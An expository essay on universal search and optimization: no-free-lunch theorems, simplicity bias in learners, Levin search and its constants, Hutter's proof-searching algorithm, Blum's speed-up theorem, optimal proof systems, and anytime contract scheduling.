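Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, studied classification, where a learner sees the correct labels of some items and guesses the rest. They found that under simplicity weighting some learner does better than chance, a result they called extremely weak. They proved a much stronger result for a learner that chooses the simplest rule consistent with the labels it has seen. Suppose a 5,000-bit program gives the correct label for each of ten million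 items, and the learner has seen a million of those labels. If the known labels are well spread, this learner gets at most about 1% of the others wrong.

A learner's accuracy depends on how its training items are spread across the whole set. In one of their examples, the items are the sixteen strings of four bits, and the label is the first bit. A learner trained only on the eight strings beginning with 0 will probably predict 0 for every string, and so be wrong about the other eight. If it were trained on a random selection of strings, it would probably learn the right rule.

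A needle function is almost trivial to predict, because a predictor that always guesses 0 is right for 999,999 candidates in a million. But an optimizer that expects 0 everywhere has learned nothing about the one candidate it needs to find. An optimizer must also choose which data to collect, and each evaluation it uses to learn about the function is one it cannot use on the candidate that currently looks best.

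There is evidence that trained neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas and measured the probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to each. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for the sequence grew longer. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random settings favoured repetitive strings. The researchers also arranged tables of data about airline delays and other subjects as images. Networks designed for pictures learned to classify these images well, although the data had no spatial structure.

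Goldblum and colleagues concluded that real data and neural networks are both biased toward simplicity, so one learner can handle many subjects. They also calculated that if a user tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and chooses the best, there is a 99% probability that its accuracy on new examples from the same source will be within 3.4 percentage points of its test result. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) compares learners on functions of seven bits. Averaged over every possible function, any learner is wrong on half of unseen inputs, but a neural network does better than chance on the simpler functions.

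### A preference for simplicity is an assumption

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that work of this kind doesn't refute those theorems. It assumes that simple problems are more probable and then finds, unsurprisingly, that some methods are better than others. In Wolpert's example, two scientists test several learning methods on held-out data, and one adopts the method that did best while the other adopts the worst. They do equally well on a uniform average over all problems. Wolpert argues that preferring the first scientist's approach, as everyone would, already involves an assumption about which problems the world contains.

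This is correct, but the uniform average is also an assumption about the world. *General-purpose optimization through information maximization* (Lockett, 2012) observes that a world in which the no-free-lunch theorems applied to every problem would be utterly unpredictable. Simplicity weighting is a much more reasonable assumption, but Sterkenburg points out that even the premise that some program generates the data is hard to evaluate.

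Experience alone cannot justify the assumption that simple problems are more likely, either. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) apply the no-free-lunch argument to whole series of problems. However many simple problems a learner has met, each possible function comes next in equally many of the possible continuations of the series. They therefore ask what the data in Goldblum and colleagues' explanation are simple relative to, and why. In one of their examples, a function on the numbers 0 to 18 has the values 4, 8 and 11 at the points 4, 8 and 11. Most people would guess that f(x) = x, which gives 0 at x = 0. But the remainder of x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 after division by 19 fits all three points equally well and gives 9 at x = 0. This second function would be the simpler one in a language that had a short name for it.

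Their answer is to measure programs on a computer that has access to everything the user already knows. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a short command can download it. They prove that on such a computer, Solomonoff's method loses to a rival predictor by more than a constant only if the rival's code contains additional information about the data. The result doesn't assume that the world is simple, and it gives a principled reason to prefer some reference machines to others. But it guarantees only that the method will do nearly as well as its realistic rivals, and all of them may predict badly. It also ignores the limits on computing time that every real predictor faces.

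Background knowledge helps an optimizer when it makes the right candidates easier to describe, but it cannot remove Everitt and colleagues' bound. Even when the computer has background knowledge, a needle function still takes only about log₂|X| bits to describe. Needle functions therefore keep a fixed share of the probability, and the average search still grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

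## Is there one search procedure as fast as any other, up to a constant factor?

An optimizer could be universal without having the best average if, for each rival, it solved every problem within some fixed multiple of that rival's time. In the early 1970s the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin found a procedure that does this for any problem with a verifier. Levin search runs all programs in parallel, gives shorter programs more time, and stops when the verifier accepts an answer. Its weakness is that the multiple doubles with every extra bit in the rival's program.

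### A theorem without a proof

In 1965 Andrei Kolmogorov used a universal computer to define the complexity of an object. Levin recalls in *Hardness of Search Problems* noticing that the same idea gives a fastest algorithm for any search problem, up to a constant factor. Kolmogorov, who supervised Levin's doctorate, thought this too abstract and straightforward to publish. He was more interested in a side remark that a puzzle about fitting tiles together can represent every other search problem. By 1972 Levin was in trouble with the authorities and feared a ban on publishing, so Kolmogorov agreed to support a paper on the optimal algorithm if it also covered the tiling puzzle and others like it.

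Levin's *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) stated both results in two pages. The part about puzzles became famous, along with similar work by Stephen Cook, but few readers noticed the optimal algorithm. The paper contains no proofs, as Lipton observes in *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011). It doesn't describe the algorithm either, according to Trakhtenbrot's *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms* (1984). Trakhtenbrot's colleagues in Novosibirsk never learned what Levin's method was, and Vladimir Sazonov published a different method in 1980.

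In a search problem, as Levin defines it, the solver receives some x and must find a y that a fast program can confirm as a solution. In factoring, x might be 8,633 and y the pair 89 and 97. "Fast" means that the program runs in *polynomial time*, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of x, such as its square or cube. By Levin's theorem, every such problem has an algorithm that takes at most a fixed multiple of the time any given competing algorithm takes, plus a polynomial number of extra steps.

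An optimization problem such as planning a delivery route fits this form if the user asks for any route under 100 km, but not if the user asks for the shortest one.

### Running every program at once

*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) starts with the case of two algorithms. A user who doesn't know which is faster can run both at half speed and stop when either finds the answer. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster algorithm alone.

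Levin search divides its time among all programs. There are infinitely many, so they can't get equal shares. A program p with l(p) bits gets a share of 2^(−l(p)), which is also the probability of producing p by tossing a coin. No program can be the beginning of another, which ensures that the shares add up to at most 1. Most of these programs crash, run forever or print nonsense, and a verifier rejects any wrong answers they give.

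No computer can run infinitely many programs at once, so Schaul and Schmidhuber's *Towards Practical Universal Search* describes a version that works in phases. In phase k, it runs every program p of at most k bits for up to 2^(k−l(p)) steps and tests any output with the verifier. If no output passes, it moves to phase k + 1 and restarts every program with twice as much time.

Suppose a tiny programming language has only four programs, with the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111. They get the following numbers of steps:

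| Phase | Program 0 | Program 10 | Program 110 | Program 111 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 32 |

If only program 110 can solve the problem, and it needs 4 steps including the check, it succeeds in phase 5. By then the search has used 56 steps: 28 in the first four phases, 24 on the first two programs in phase 5, and 4 on program 110.

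The general bound follows in the same way. Let p be any program that solves the problem in t steps, including the time to check its answer. It succeeds, at the latest, in the first phase k for which 2^(k−l(p)) is at least t. The phase before gave it too little time, so 2^k is less than 2 · 2^(l(p)) · t. Phase k takes at most 2^k steps, because the shares add up to at most 1, and all the phases up to and including k take less than 2^(k+1). The whole search therefore takes less than

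4 · 2^(l(p)) · t steps.

The 4 comes from working in phases and restarting the programs. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives the bound as 2^(l(p)) · t when the programs run truly in parallel. Both formulas ignore the time spent interpreting programs and switching between them. On an ordinary Turing machine, this can add a factor that grows slowly with t, so Levin stated the theorem for a more flexible kind of machine that Kolmogorov had helped to design.

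Nobody needs to know p in advance, and p only has to work on x. For each x, the search is as fast as the best program for that x, up to a factor that depends only on the program. If some program factors n-digit numbers in time proportional to n³, so does Levin search, provided that checking the factors takes no longer than that.

A longer program can find an answer before a shorter one only if it is much faster. A 30-bit program gets 1/1,024 as much time as a 20-bit program, so it has to be more than 1,024 times faster. Levin later expressed this as a measure of complexity that includes time. The complexity Kt of an answer is the smallest value of l(p) + log₂ T over all programs p that produce it, where T is the time p takes, including the check. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps scores about 30, and a 30-bit program that runs for 10 steps scores about 33. Levin search tries answers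 roughly in order of increasing Kt. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable, because a program that has run for too long can no longer lower the score.

Soviet mathematicians had argued since the 1950s about whether some problems can be solved only by *perebor*, the Russian word for brute-force search. Trakhtenbrot points out that Levin search is itself a perebor through all possible answers in an unusual order, yet no other method can beat it by more than a constant factor.

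### What the constant costs

Levin search takes about 2^20, or a million, times as long as a solver with a 20-bit program. The factor is about 10^15 for a 50-bit program and 10^301 for a 1,000-bit program, which is only 125 characters of ordinary code, or about two lines. If each solver took a millionth of a second by itself, the search would take about one second for the first, 36 years for the second and more than 10^287 years for the third.

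These figures are upper limits, since some other program may succeed sooner. For example, a program can contain the answer and print it. Any route for twenty customers fits into 62 bits, so if a route under 100 km exists, a program of 62 bits plus a short print instruction will produce it. Levin search reaches this program long before a 1,000-bit route planner, and in effect it has tried the possible routes one by one.

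The 1,000-bit planner starts to matter only when the answer takes about 1,000 bits to describe. A route with no pattern reaches that length at roughly 170 customers, but by then the factor is already 10^301. Levin search over a general-purpose language is therefore practical only when a very short program can find an answer quickly.

### Why this is not a free lunch

Levin's theorem is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem because they assume the solver has different information. A black-box optimizer can only test candidates, while Levin search gives every program the problem itself, such as the number 8,633 or a table of distances, to calculate with. The no-free-lunch theorem also counts only distinct evaluations and ignores computing time, whereas Levin's theorem counts every step, including repeated evaluations.

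There would be no contradiction even if the verifier were a black box and the problem came with no other information. Suppose exactly one of a million candidates is acceptable, number 738,201. A rival program that tries that candidate first finishes almost immediately. Its code has to contain the number, which takes 20 bits, so the slowdown Levin's theorem allows relative to this rival is a factor of at least 2^20. That is more than the number of candidates, so checking every candidate in turn would satisfy the same bound.

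For a single finite set of candidates, the constant can thus be as large as the whole search. Levin's guarantee is informative for an unlimited series of problems, such as factoring numbers of every length. One program of fixed length may solve the whole series, in which case the constant stays the same as the problems grow.

### An algorithm for NP problems that we may already have

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time whenever the answer is yes. A standard example is SAT, which asks whether any true-or-false settings of a formula's variables satisfy all its conditions. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can answer in polynomial time. Whether P = NP is an open question.

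Suppose P = NP. Then some program p finds satisfying settings for every satisfiable formula in polynomial time, say n³ steps for a formula of n symbols. Levin search finds them in fewer than 4 · 2^(l(p)) · n³ steps, plus the time for checking. The total is also polynomial because l(p) doesn't depend on n. Programmers can already write Levin search, so if P = NP, we already have a polynomial-time algorithm for finding solutions to NP problems, although nobody knows that it runs in polynomial time. This would be true even if we learned nothing about p from the proof that P = NP.

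However, Levin search runs forever if no settings satisfy the formula. Trakhtenbrot mentions the open question of whether any algorithm is optimal for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, which the computer scientist Juris Hartmanis promoted.

In *If P=NP then we HAVE an alg for SAT*, Gasarch (2018) reports a slightly weaker result for the yes-or-no question of whether a formula is satisfiable. If P = NP, a program that somebody could write now answers this question in polynomial time for all but finitely many formulas. If a polynomial-time method for factoring exists, somebody could also write a program now that always factors correctly in polynomial time. This is possible because fast tests for prime numbers can check whether a proposed factorization is complete.

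The number of exceptions is finite but may be very large. *P NP need not give SAT algorithm* (2018) gives a version of the SAT program by Marzio De Biasi. For a formula of n symbols, it searches for a program of fewer than log log n bits that is correct on every formula with fewer than log log n symbols, then uses that program's answer. With logarithms to base 2, it doesn't try 50-bit programs until the formula has more than 2^(2^50) symbols, so the exceptions could include every satisfiable formula anybody will ever write down. The post also proves that a common type of argument, one that would still work if all programs could consult the same outside source of answers, cannot remove the exceptions. Gasarch calls the factoring algorithm "insane" and would like a formal way to exclude such constructions.

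### Could longer programs cost less?

Levin search would be much more useful if the constant grew more slowly with the length of the competing program. If it grew as the square of the length, the constant for a 1,000-bit solver would be a million instead of 10^301. *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* (Trevisan, 2010) proves that no universal search for SAT can achieve this, or any other polynomial dependence on length, unless P = NP.

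The proof starts with any satisfiable formula φ and a program that stores a set of satisfying settings for φ in its code. The program prints these settings when its input is φ and searches exhaustively when its input is any other formula. The program is only a little longer than φ, and on φ it takes little more time than it needs to read the input.

Now suppose that some universal search is slower than each rival by a factor at most polynomial in the lengths of the rival and the formula. The length of the rival for φ and its running time on φ are both roughly proportional to the length of φ, so the universal search solves φ in polynomial time. Nobody has to write the rival program or know the settings, because the guarantee covers every possible program. Since φ could be any satisfiable formula, the universal search solves them all in polynomial time, so P = NP. Conversely, if P = NP, a polynomial-time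 solver for SAT meets the requirement.

Excluding rivals that work on only one formula doesn't help, because Trevisan's programs solve every satisfiable formula correctly, though they are very slow on all but one. A constant that grew at a rate between polynomial and exponential would also have large consequences. If it grew as 2^√l for programs of l bits, the same argument would give a SAT solver that takes roughly 2^√n steps on formulas of n symbols.

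So the huge constant isn't a defect of Levin's particular schedule. Some programs already contain the answer, and a search that matched their speed to within a small constant factor would itself find answers quickly.

### Is the constant always enormous?

Hutter considers Levin search "nice in theory" but not applicable in its basic form, because its constants are huge. Schaul and Schmidhuber also call the method impractical when the fastest solver is 50 bits or longer.

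In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) doubts that the constants have to be so large. Levin infers that people must have some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing, since they proved Fermat's Last Theorem with brains that evolved for jumping in trees. Each wasted bit in an idea's description doubles the search time, so this would require an internal language in which useful ideas have extremely short descriptions. Levin suspects that brains have such a language, because people largely agree about which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome, but admits that "this is just a feeling".

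Levin also poses a precise version of the question, about coloring the points of a network with three colors so that no two connected points match. He asks whether there is an algorithm for this that no rival can beat by a factor of 10 on infinitely many networks, or whether every algorithm has a rival that beats it by that much. Trevisan's theorem doesn't answer this, because a program with one stored answer is faster on only one problem.

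Human success in mathematics is weak evidence that the constants are small. Mathematicians choose problems they have some chance of solving, and they build on centuries of earlier work, which makes the next step much shorter to describe. Levin replies that today's computers can search all the mathematical literature too. Human success still suggests that a well-chosen language can make the constant tolerable on the problems people care about. Such a language could still be universal, but it would give longer codes to programs people rarely need.

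Schaul and Schmidhuber tested a small version of this idea on 100 formulas with 250 variables each, half of them unsatisfiable. They combined two existing solvers, one that is fast on satisfiable formulas but never stops on unsatisfiable ones, and a slower one that handles both. The fast solver's running time also depends heavily on the random numbers it uses. They gave the slow solver a two-bit code and the fast one a series of codes, one for each set of random numbers. By construction, the combined search is never more than three times slower than the better solver.

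Trying many sets of random numbers can even make a solver faster on average. Suppose a solver takes either 1 second or 1,000 seconds with equal probability, averaging about 500 seconds. If a computer divides its time among runs with different sets of random numbers, giving half to the first run, a quarter to the second and so on, the average falls to about 12 seconds.

Schaul and Schmidhuber acknowledge that the language has to be either general or fast. The factor of three applies only to the two solvers they chose, and their language couldn't express any others. Achille and Soatto study Levin's guarantees with a language model in place of the universal computer, a change that requires entirely different proofs.

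It is easy to make such a system formally universal again. Schaul and Schmidhuber point out that a specialized language can always include a general-purpose one as a fallback, with longer codes. If the fallback gets a thousandth of the computing time, the chosen solvers lose only about 0.1% of their speed, and the search again matches every possible program up to a constant factor. But on a formula the chosen solvers cannot handle, the system must rely on ordinary Levin search running at a thousandth of its normal speed.

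## Is there a fastest program for problems whose answers cannot be checked?

Levin search can find a dispatcher a route under 100 km, but it cannot show that a route is the shortest. Suppose it returns a route of 94 km, and the dispatcher then asks for one under 94 km. If there is none, the search runs forever, because no answer passes the verifier.

Exhaustive search eventually answers the question, though better programs are faster. A universal method cannot run every program and take the first answer, because many programs print wrong answers and no verifier would reject them. Some problems of this kind don't even have a fastest program for a universal method to match.

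### Blum's speed-up theorem

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some computable problems have no fastest program. *Ten Years of Speedup* (van Emde Boas, 1975) gives the general statement. For any rate of improvement, such as cutting the running time to its square root, there is a problem for which every correct program can be replaced by another that is better by at least that much on all but finitely many inputs. The new program can be improved in the same way, and so on without end. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2005), Blum wanted a theory that did not depend on any particular machine, and his definition of a resource covers memory as well as time.

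Sheffield (2023), in *asymptotes in asymptotics*, sketches a proof for the square root. The proof numbers all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and defines a problem with one yes-or-no answer for each whole number n. To determine that answer, a procedure runs programs 1 to n on the input n, giving program i at most 2^(2^(n−i)) steps. Among the programs that finish in time, it takes the lowest-numbered one that it has not already contradicted at a smaller n, and gives the opposite of that program's answer. If there is no such program, the answer is "no".

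If program i keeps finishing within 2^(2^(n−i)) steps as n grows, it will eventually give a wrong answer, because only the i − 1 programs ahead of it can delay its turn, and each can do so only once. If program i solves the problem, it must therefore take more steps than that for all but finitely many n.

The procedure is slow because it has to simulate program 1 for up to 2^(2^(n−1)) steps, which is about 4.3 billion for n = 6. But it contradicts each program at most once, so a short table can record where it contradicts each of the first k programs, if it does. A program that contains this table can skip those simulations. For n = 6, a table for program 1 cuts the longest simulation to 65,536 steps, a table for programs 1 and 2 cuts it to 256, and a table for the first three cuts it to 16. Covering one more program reduces the time to about its square root, so a program with a long enough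 table is faster than any given program.

The correct table always exists, but no general method can find it. Filling it in requires knowing whether a program that has never finished early will ever do so. Van Emde Boas describes a version that stores only the number of programs, among the first k, that the procedure will ever contradict. This number is between 0 and k, so one of k + 1 candidate programs must be correct. The candidates are all about equally fast, and no general method can tell which one is right. This version is short, but it is slow until it has found all the contradictions, which may not happen until n is enormous.

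As van Emde Boas notes, a program that becomes faster only for inputs beyond 10^1000 is worthless in practice. Blum constructed his problem solely so that it would have no fastest program, and the theorem doesn't show that route planning lacks one too. The theorem does rule out a solver that, on every computable problem, runs within a constant factor of the time taken by any other program for that problem. It also rules out a perfect program optimizer, which would turn any program into the fastest one that does the same job.

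### Searching for proofs instead of answers

If a program could list a set of correct programs for a problem, it could also run them all in parallel and stop at the first answer. So no program can list the ever-faster programs for Blum's problem, since running them together would produce a program that none of them could beat by much. But a computer can list all the *provably* correct programs by going through every possible proof. Hutter used this fact to design an algorithm that needs no verifier.

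The user supplies a precise specification of the problem, such as a slow program that finds the shortest route by exhaustive search. The user also chooses a formal system, a set of axioms and rules in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The algorithm then does three things at once:

1. With 10% of the computing time, it goes through all proofs in order of length. Whenever one shows that some program p always gives the same answer as the user's program and takes at most t(x) steps on any input x, the algorithm adds p and t to a list.
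2. With another 10%, it calculates the listed bounds for the input at hand, such as today's map, and keeps track of the program with the lowest bound so far. As in Levin search, longer programs and bounds get less time.
3. With the remaining 80%, it runs the program with the lowest bound for 1 step, then from the beginning for 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on. Before each run, it switches to a better program if it has found one. It prints the first answer that any of these runs produces.

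The answer must be right if the formal system proves only true statements, because the proof covers every input. For every program p with a provable bound t, the algorithm takes at most

5 · t(x) + d · T(x) + c

steps, where T(x) is the time needed to calculate t(x), and the constants c and d depend on p but not on x.

The factor of 5 comes partly from the doubling runs, which, like the phases of Levin search, take at most 4 times as many steps as the best program needs. If the best program needs 1,100 steps, for example, the runs of up to 1,024 steps all fail and the run of 2,048 succeeds, for a total of at most 4,095 steps. Since these runs get only 80% of the time, the factor becomes 4/0.8 = 5.

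The constant c covers the search for the proof, and it at least doubles with every extra bit in the proof. There are about 10^301 strings of up to 1,000 bits to search, and a real proof about a route planner would be much longer. Unlike Levin's factor, c is added rather than multiplied, so it matters less as the problems grow. The algorithm can also save its progress through the proofs, so a user with many problems of the same type needs to run the search only once.

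The remaining term, d · T(x), is small only if the bound is easy to calculate. Hutter mentions the shortest-route problem as one where it may not be. A clever planner may finish much sooner on most maps than any simple formula predicts. The only good bound is then the planner's actual running time, which the algorithm can calculate only by running the planner. T(x) is then as large as the running time, and the slowdown becomes a factor of 5 + d, where d doubles with every extra bit in the planner and its bound. On such problems, the slowdown of Hutter's algorithm is no better than that of Levin search, though Hutter's algorithm can certify that a route is the shortest.

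### Multiplying matrices

Hutter's main example is multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers). The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and in 2002 nobody knew how fast the best method was. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a method in October 2026 that takes about n^2.25 steps. It also reports that OpenAI proved in November that no arithmetic circuit, which only adds and multiplies numbers, can improve on that exponent. If Hutter's formal system can prove that the method works and how fast it is, his algorithm already matched it to within a factor of 5 on large enough matrices in 2002, even though nobody knew the method then. Those matrices would have to be far too large for any real computer.

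Hutter chose this example because checking a product seemed to take as long as computing one, which would make Levin search useless. Sheffield points out that a random check is much quicker. To test whether A times B equals C, the check multiplies a random column v of 0s and 1s by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times v. This takes about n² steps. A wrong C passes at most half the time, so it passes twenty tests in a row less than once in a million tries. With this check, Levin search multiplies matrices as fast as any method, up to a constant factor and a small chance of error.

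### What proofs leave out

On Blum's problem, Hutter's algorithm comes within a factor of 5 of every program with a provable, easily calculated time bound. Programs with longer tables are still faster on large inputs, but the chosen axioms cannot prove them correct. Chen and Flum observe in *On Optimal Inverters* that stronger axioms may reveal faster programs, but no computable set of true axioms can prove every correct program correct.

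The axioms cannot prove that Hutter's algorithm is correct, a point Hutter credits to van Emde Boas. If the axioms contradicted each other, they would prove every statement, including that a wrong program was right, and the algorithm might print that program's answer. To prove that the algorithm always works, the system would therefore have to prove its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel showed no consistent system of this strength can do. Chen and Flum prove that, for an algorithm closely related to Hutter's, a stronger system can prove the algorithm correct if and only if it can prove the original axioms consistent.

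### Tautologies and the best proof system

A more specific question is whether there is a fastest way to recognize *tautologies*, formulas that are true however their variables are set, such as "A or not A". Programmers can translate a true claim such as "no route on this map is shorter than 94 km" into a tautology. Its variables describe a possible route, and the formula is true if that route is invalid or at least 94 km long.

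A *proof system* for tautologies is a fast program that reads a proof and outputs the formula it proves. Every tautology must have a proof, and no other formula may have one. A truth table counts as a proof, but for 100 variables it has 2^100 rows, and other systems often have much shorter proofs. *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems* (Egidy, 2026) calls a system *optimal* if its proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system. A system is *p-optimal* if, for each rival system, a polynomial-time program can translate the rival's proofs into its own.

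In 1989 Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák proved that a p-optimal proof system for tautologies exists if and only if there is an optimal algorithm for recognizing them. "Optimal" is weaker here than in Levin's theorem. On any tautology, an optimal algorithm's running time is at most polynomial in the formula's length and the running time of any other algorithm that recognizes tautologies. The definition does not limit its running time on other formulas.

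Chen and Flum explain half of this result with *inverters*. An inverter of a program F takes one of F's outputs and finds an input that produces it. In these terms, Levin's theorem is that every program has an optimal inverter. If F is a proof system, its inverters find proofs. Suppose F is p-optimal, and let B be any program that recognizes tautologies. When B accepts a formula, the record of its steps is a kind of proof, and a fast program can translate it into a proof in F. Running B and translating the record is therefore one way to find proofs in F, so the optimal inverter is nearly as fast as B.

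For the other half, suppose A is an optimal algorithm for recognizing tautologies. We can build a new system that accepts a proof from any rival system if the proof comes with a record of A accepting the formula "this rival proves only tautologies with proofs of this length". If the rival is sound, all these formulas are tautologies. Some algorithm could recognize this series of formulas immediately, so A, being optimal, must accept them in polynomial time. The new system can therefore accept every sound rival's proofs with only a polynomial increase in length.

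An optimal algorithm for tautologies would provide much of what a universal optimizer for delivery routes needs. Levin search would find shorter and shorter routes, while the tautology algorithm tried to confirm that no shorter route existed. Together they would find and certify the shortest route in time polynomial in the time taken by any other correct method.

Some harder problems have no such algorithm. Chen and Flum present an example by Larry Stockmeyer, the set of programs that do not accept their own code within 2^n steps, where n is the length of the code. Suppose a program B recognizes this set. If B accepted its own code within 2^n steps, the code would not belong to the set, so B would be wrong. If B never accepted its own code, the code would belong to the set, and B would also be wrong. So B must accept its own code, but only after more than 2^n steps. The same is true of every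 copy of B padded with useless instructions, and since the copies behave exactly like B, B is equally slow on their codes. A better program accepts all these padded copies immediately and leaves every other input to B. Unlike with Blum's theorem, we know how to build the faster program, but it is faster only on the padded copies.

### Still open in December 2026

*Recursive Jump Operators and Optimal Proof Systems* (Egidy, 2026) described the existence of an optimal proof system for tautologies as an open question in June 2026. Researchers conjecture that none exists, and a proof of that would also show that P ≠ NP. Finding an optimal proof system would not settle whether P = NP, because one could exist either way. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP in November, but that the original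 question remained open. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) still described it as open on December 3. None of the results listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), a catalogue of OpenAI's October release, concerns optimal proof systems.

Egidy's work also shows that no argument can settle the question either way if it still works when all programs share an outside source of answers. Yet Stephen Cook and Krajíček showed in 2007 that a proof system can be optimal if it receives just one trustworthy bit of outside help for each input length. The input identifies another system and contains one of its proofs, coded so that the input's length determines both the other system and the length of the proof. The bit indicates whether all of the other system's proofs of that length prove tautologies, and so whether the optimal system can accept the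 proof.

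## How good an answer can one optimizer guarantee when it may be stopped at any moment?

A van that leaves at nine o'clock needs a route by then. Hutter's algorithm might still be searching through proofs, and Levin search would have no route to return if it had not yet found one that met the dispatcher's target. Many ordinary optimizers avoid this problem by keeping a complete answer ready and improving it while time remains. A universal search can do the same, and it then no longer needs a verifier, because it only has to compare each new route with the best one so far.

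### Answers that improve with time

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, called methods of this kind *anytime algorithms*. An anytime algorithm returns some answer whenever it is stopped, and its answers improve with running time in a well-behaved way. One of the paper's examples is a robot that has to identify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The objects arrive at irregular intervals, so the time available to analyse each image varies widely. Zilberstein (1996) notes in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* that such algorithms suit problems where computing the best answer is infeasible or uneconomical.

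A *performance profile* is a graph of the quality of an algorithm's answer against its running time. A program that prints nothing until it has finished has a profile with a single step. Hill climbing's profile usually rises quickly and then flattens. On one map, it might shorten a 120 km route to 105 km in the first second, then need another minute to reach 102 km. If a robot has several decisions to make and all their profiles flatten like this, Dean and Boddy's method gives each slice of time to the decision that would gain most from it.

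Hill climbing is *interruptible*, meaning it can be stopped at any time without warning. A *contract algorithm* must know its time limit in advance, and if stopped early it may have nothing useful to return. *Contract Scheduling with Predictions* (Angelopoulos and Kamali) gives the example of dynamic programming, which solves a problem by filling in a table of partial solutions. For a round of twenty customers, the table would have about ten million entries, each giving the shortest way to visit one group of customers and finish at a given member of it. A half-filled table contains no complete route. A planner with only a second might therefore divide the customers into districts small enough for it to complete their tables in time.

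### The price of not knowing the deadline

Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, found a way to make any contract algorithm interruptible. The computer runs it with a limit of 1 second, then again from the beginning with limits of 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. When the user interrupts, the computer returns the answer from the longest run it has finished. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run ends:

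| Length of run | Ends at | Longest finished run just before then | Elapsed time ÷ that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

The interruption time is always less than four times the length of the longest finished run. Suppose the interruption comes at time t, when the longest finished run has length L. The next run has length 2L and would end at 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2L = 4L − 1. It has not ended, so t is less than 4L, which means L is more than t/4. If extra time never makes the contract algorithm's answer worse, a computer four times as fast will therefore give an answer at least as good as the original computer would have given had the deadline been known.

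The optimizer loses time on short runs that longer ones replace and on the run that the interruption cuts off. If each run is *a* times as long as the one before, the worst ratio is *a*²/(*a* − 1), according to Angelopoulos and Kamali. The ratio is 4.5 for both *a* = 1.5, which loses more time on short runs, and *a* = 3, which can lose more on the interrupted run.

No other schedule can improve on 4 with one processor, as Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (1999). Suppose some schedule kept the ratio at or below a number r smaller than 4. We can assume that each run is longer than the last, since a run that isn't longer adds nothing. Let S_n be the total length of the first n runs. Just before run n + 1 ends, the elapsed time is S_(n+1), and the longest finished run has length S_n − S_(n−1). Therefore

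S_(n+1) ≤ r · (S_n − S_(n−1)).

Let g_n be S_(n+1)/S_n, the factor by which the total grows. Dividing both sides by S_n gives g_n ≤ r · (1 − 1/g_(n−1)). For any positive g, 1 − 1/g is at most g/4, because (g − 2)² is never negative. So g_n is at most r/4 times g_(n−1). Since r/4 is less than 1, the growth factor eventually falls below 1, which is impossible because each run adds to the total. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) notes that, under mild assumptions, only doubling schedules achieve a ratio of 4.

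More processors reduce the loss. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, proved that the best possible ratio for m processors is (m + 1)^((m+1)/m)/m. This is about 2.6 for two processors, 1.4 for ten and 1.06 for a hundred.

Information about the deadline also helps. A doubling schedule can start with a run of any length, so the computer can time a run to end just before the expected interruption. If the forecast is right, that run takes up about half of the elapsed time, for a ratio of about 2, and if it is wrong, the ratio is still at most 4. But an interruption slightly earlier than expected can come before the run finishes and bring the ratio back to almost 4, so it is safer to have the run end with some time to spare. Angelopoulos and Kamali also studied forecasts made up of n yes-or-no answers about when the interruption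 will come. They proved that no schedule with a worst-case ratio of 4 can guarantee a ratio below 2^(1 + 1/2^n), even when all the answers are correct. For a single answer, this limit is about 2.8.

### A universal anytime optimizer

The phases of Levin search use the same doubling. To turn Levin search into an anytime optimizer, we only have to change how it handles the programs' outputs. Whenever a program prints a valid candidate, the optimizer evaluates it and keeps the better of that candidate and the best so far. The evaluation counts toward that program's time allowance for the phase, so a program that prints worthless candidates can't take time from the others.

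Suppose program p finds a candidate of value v in t steps, and evaluating this candidate takes e steps. The optimizer will have evaluated it, at the latest, by the end of the first phase in which p's allowance is at least t + e. By the same calculation as for Levin search, all the phases up to and including that one take fewer than

4 · 2^(l(p)) · (t + e)

steps, where l(p) is again the length of p in bits, if we ignore the cost of switching between programs. The optimizer gives up a candidate only for a better one, so from then on its answer is always worth at least v.

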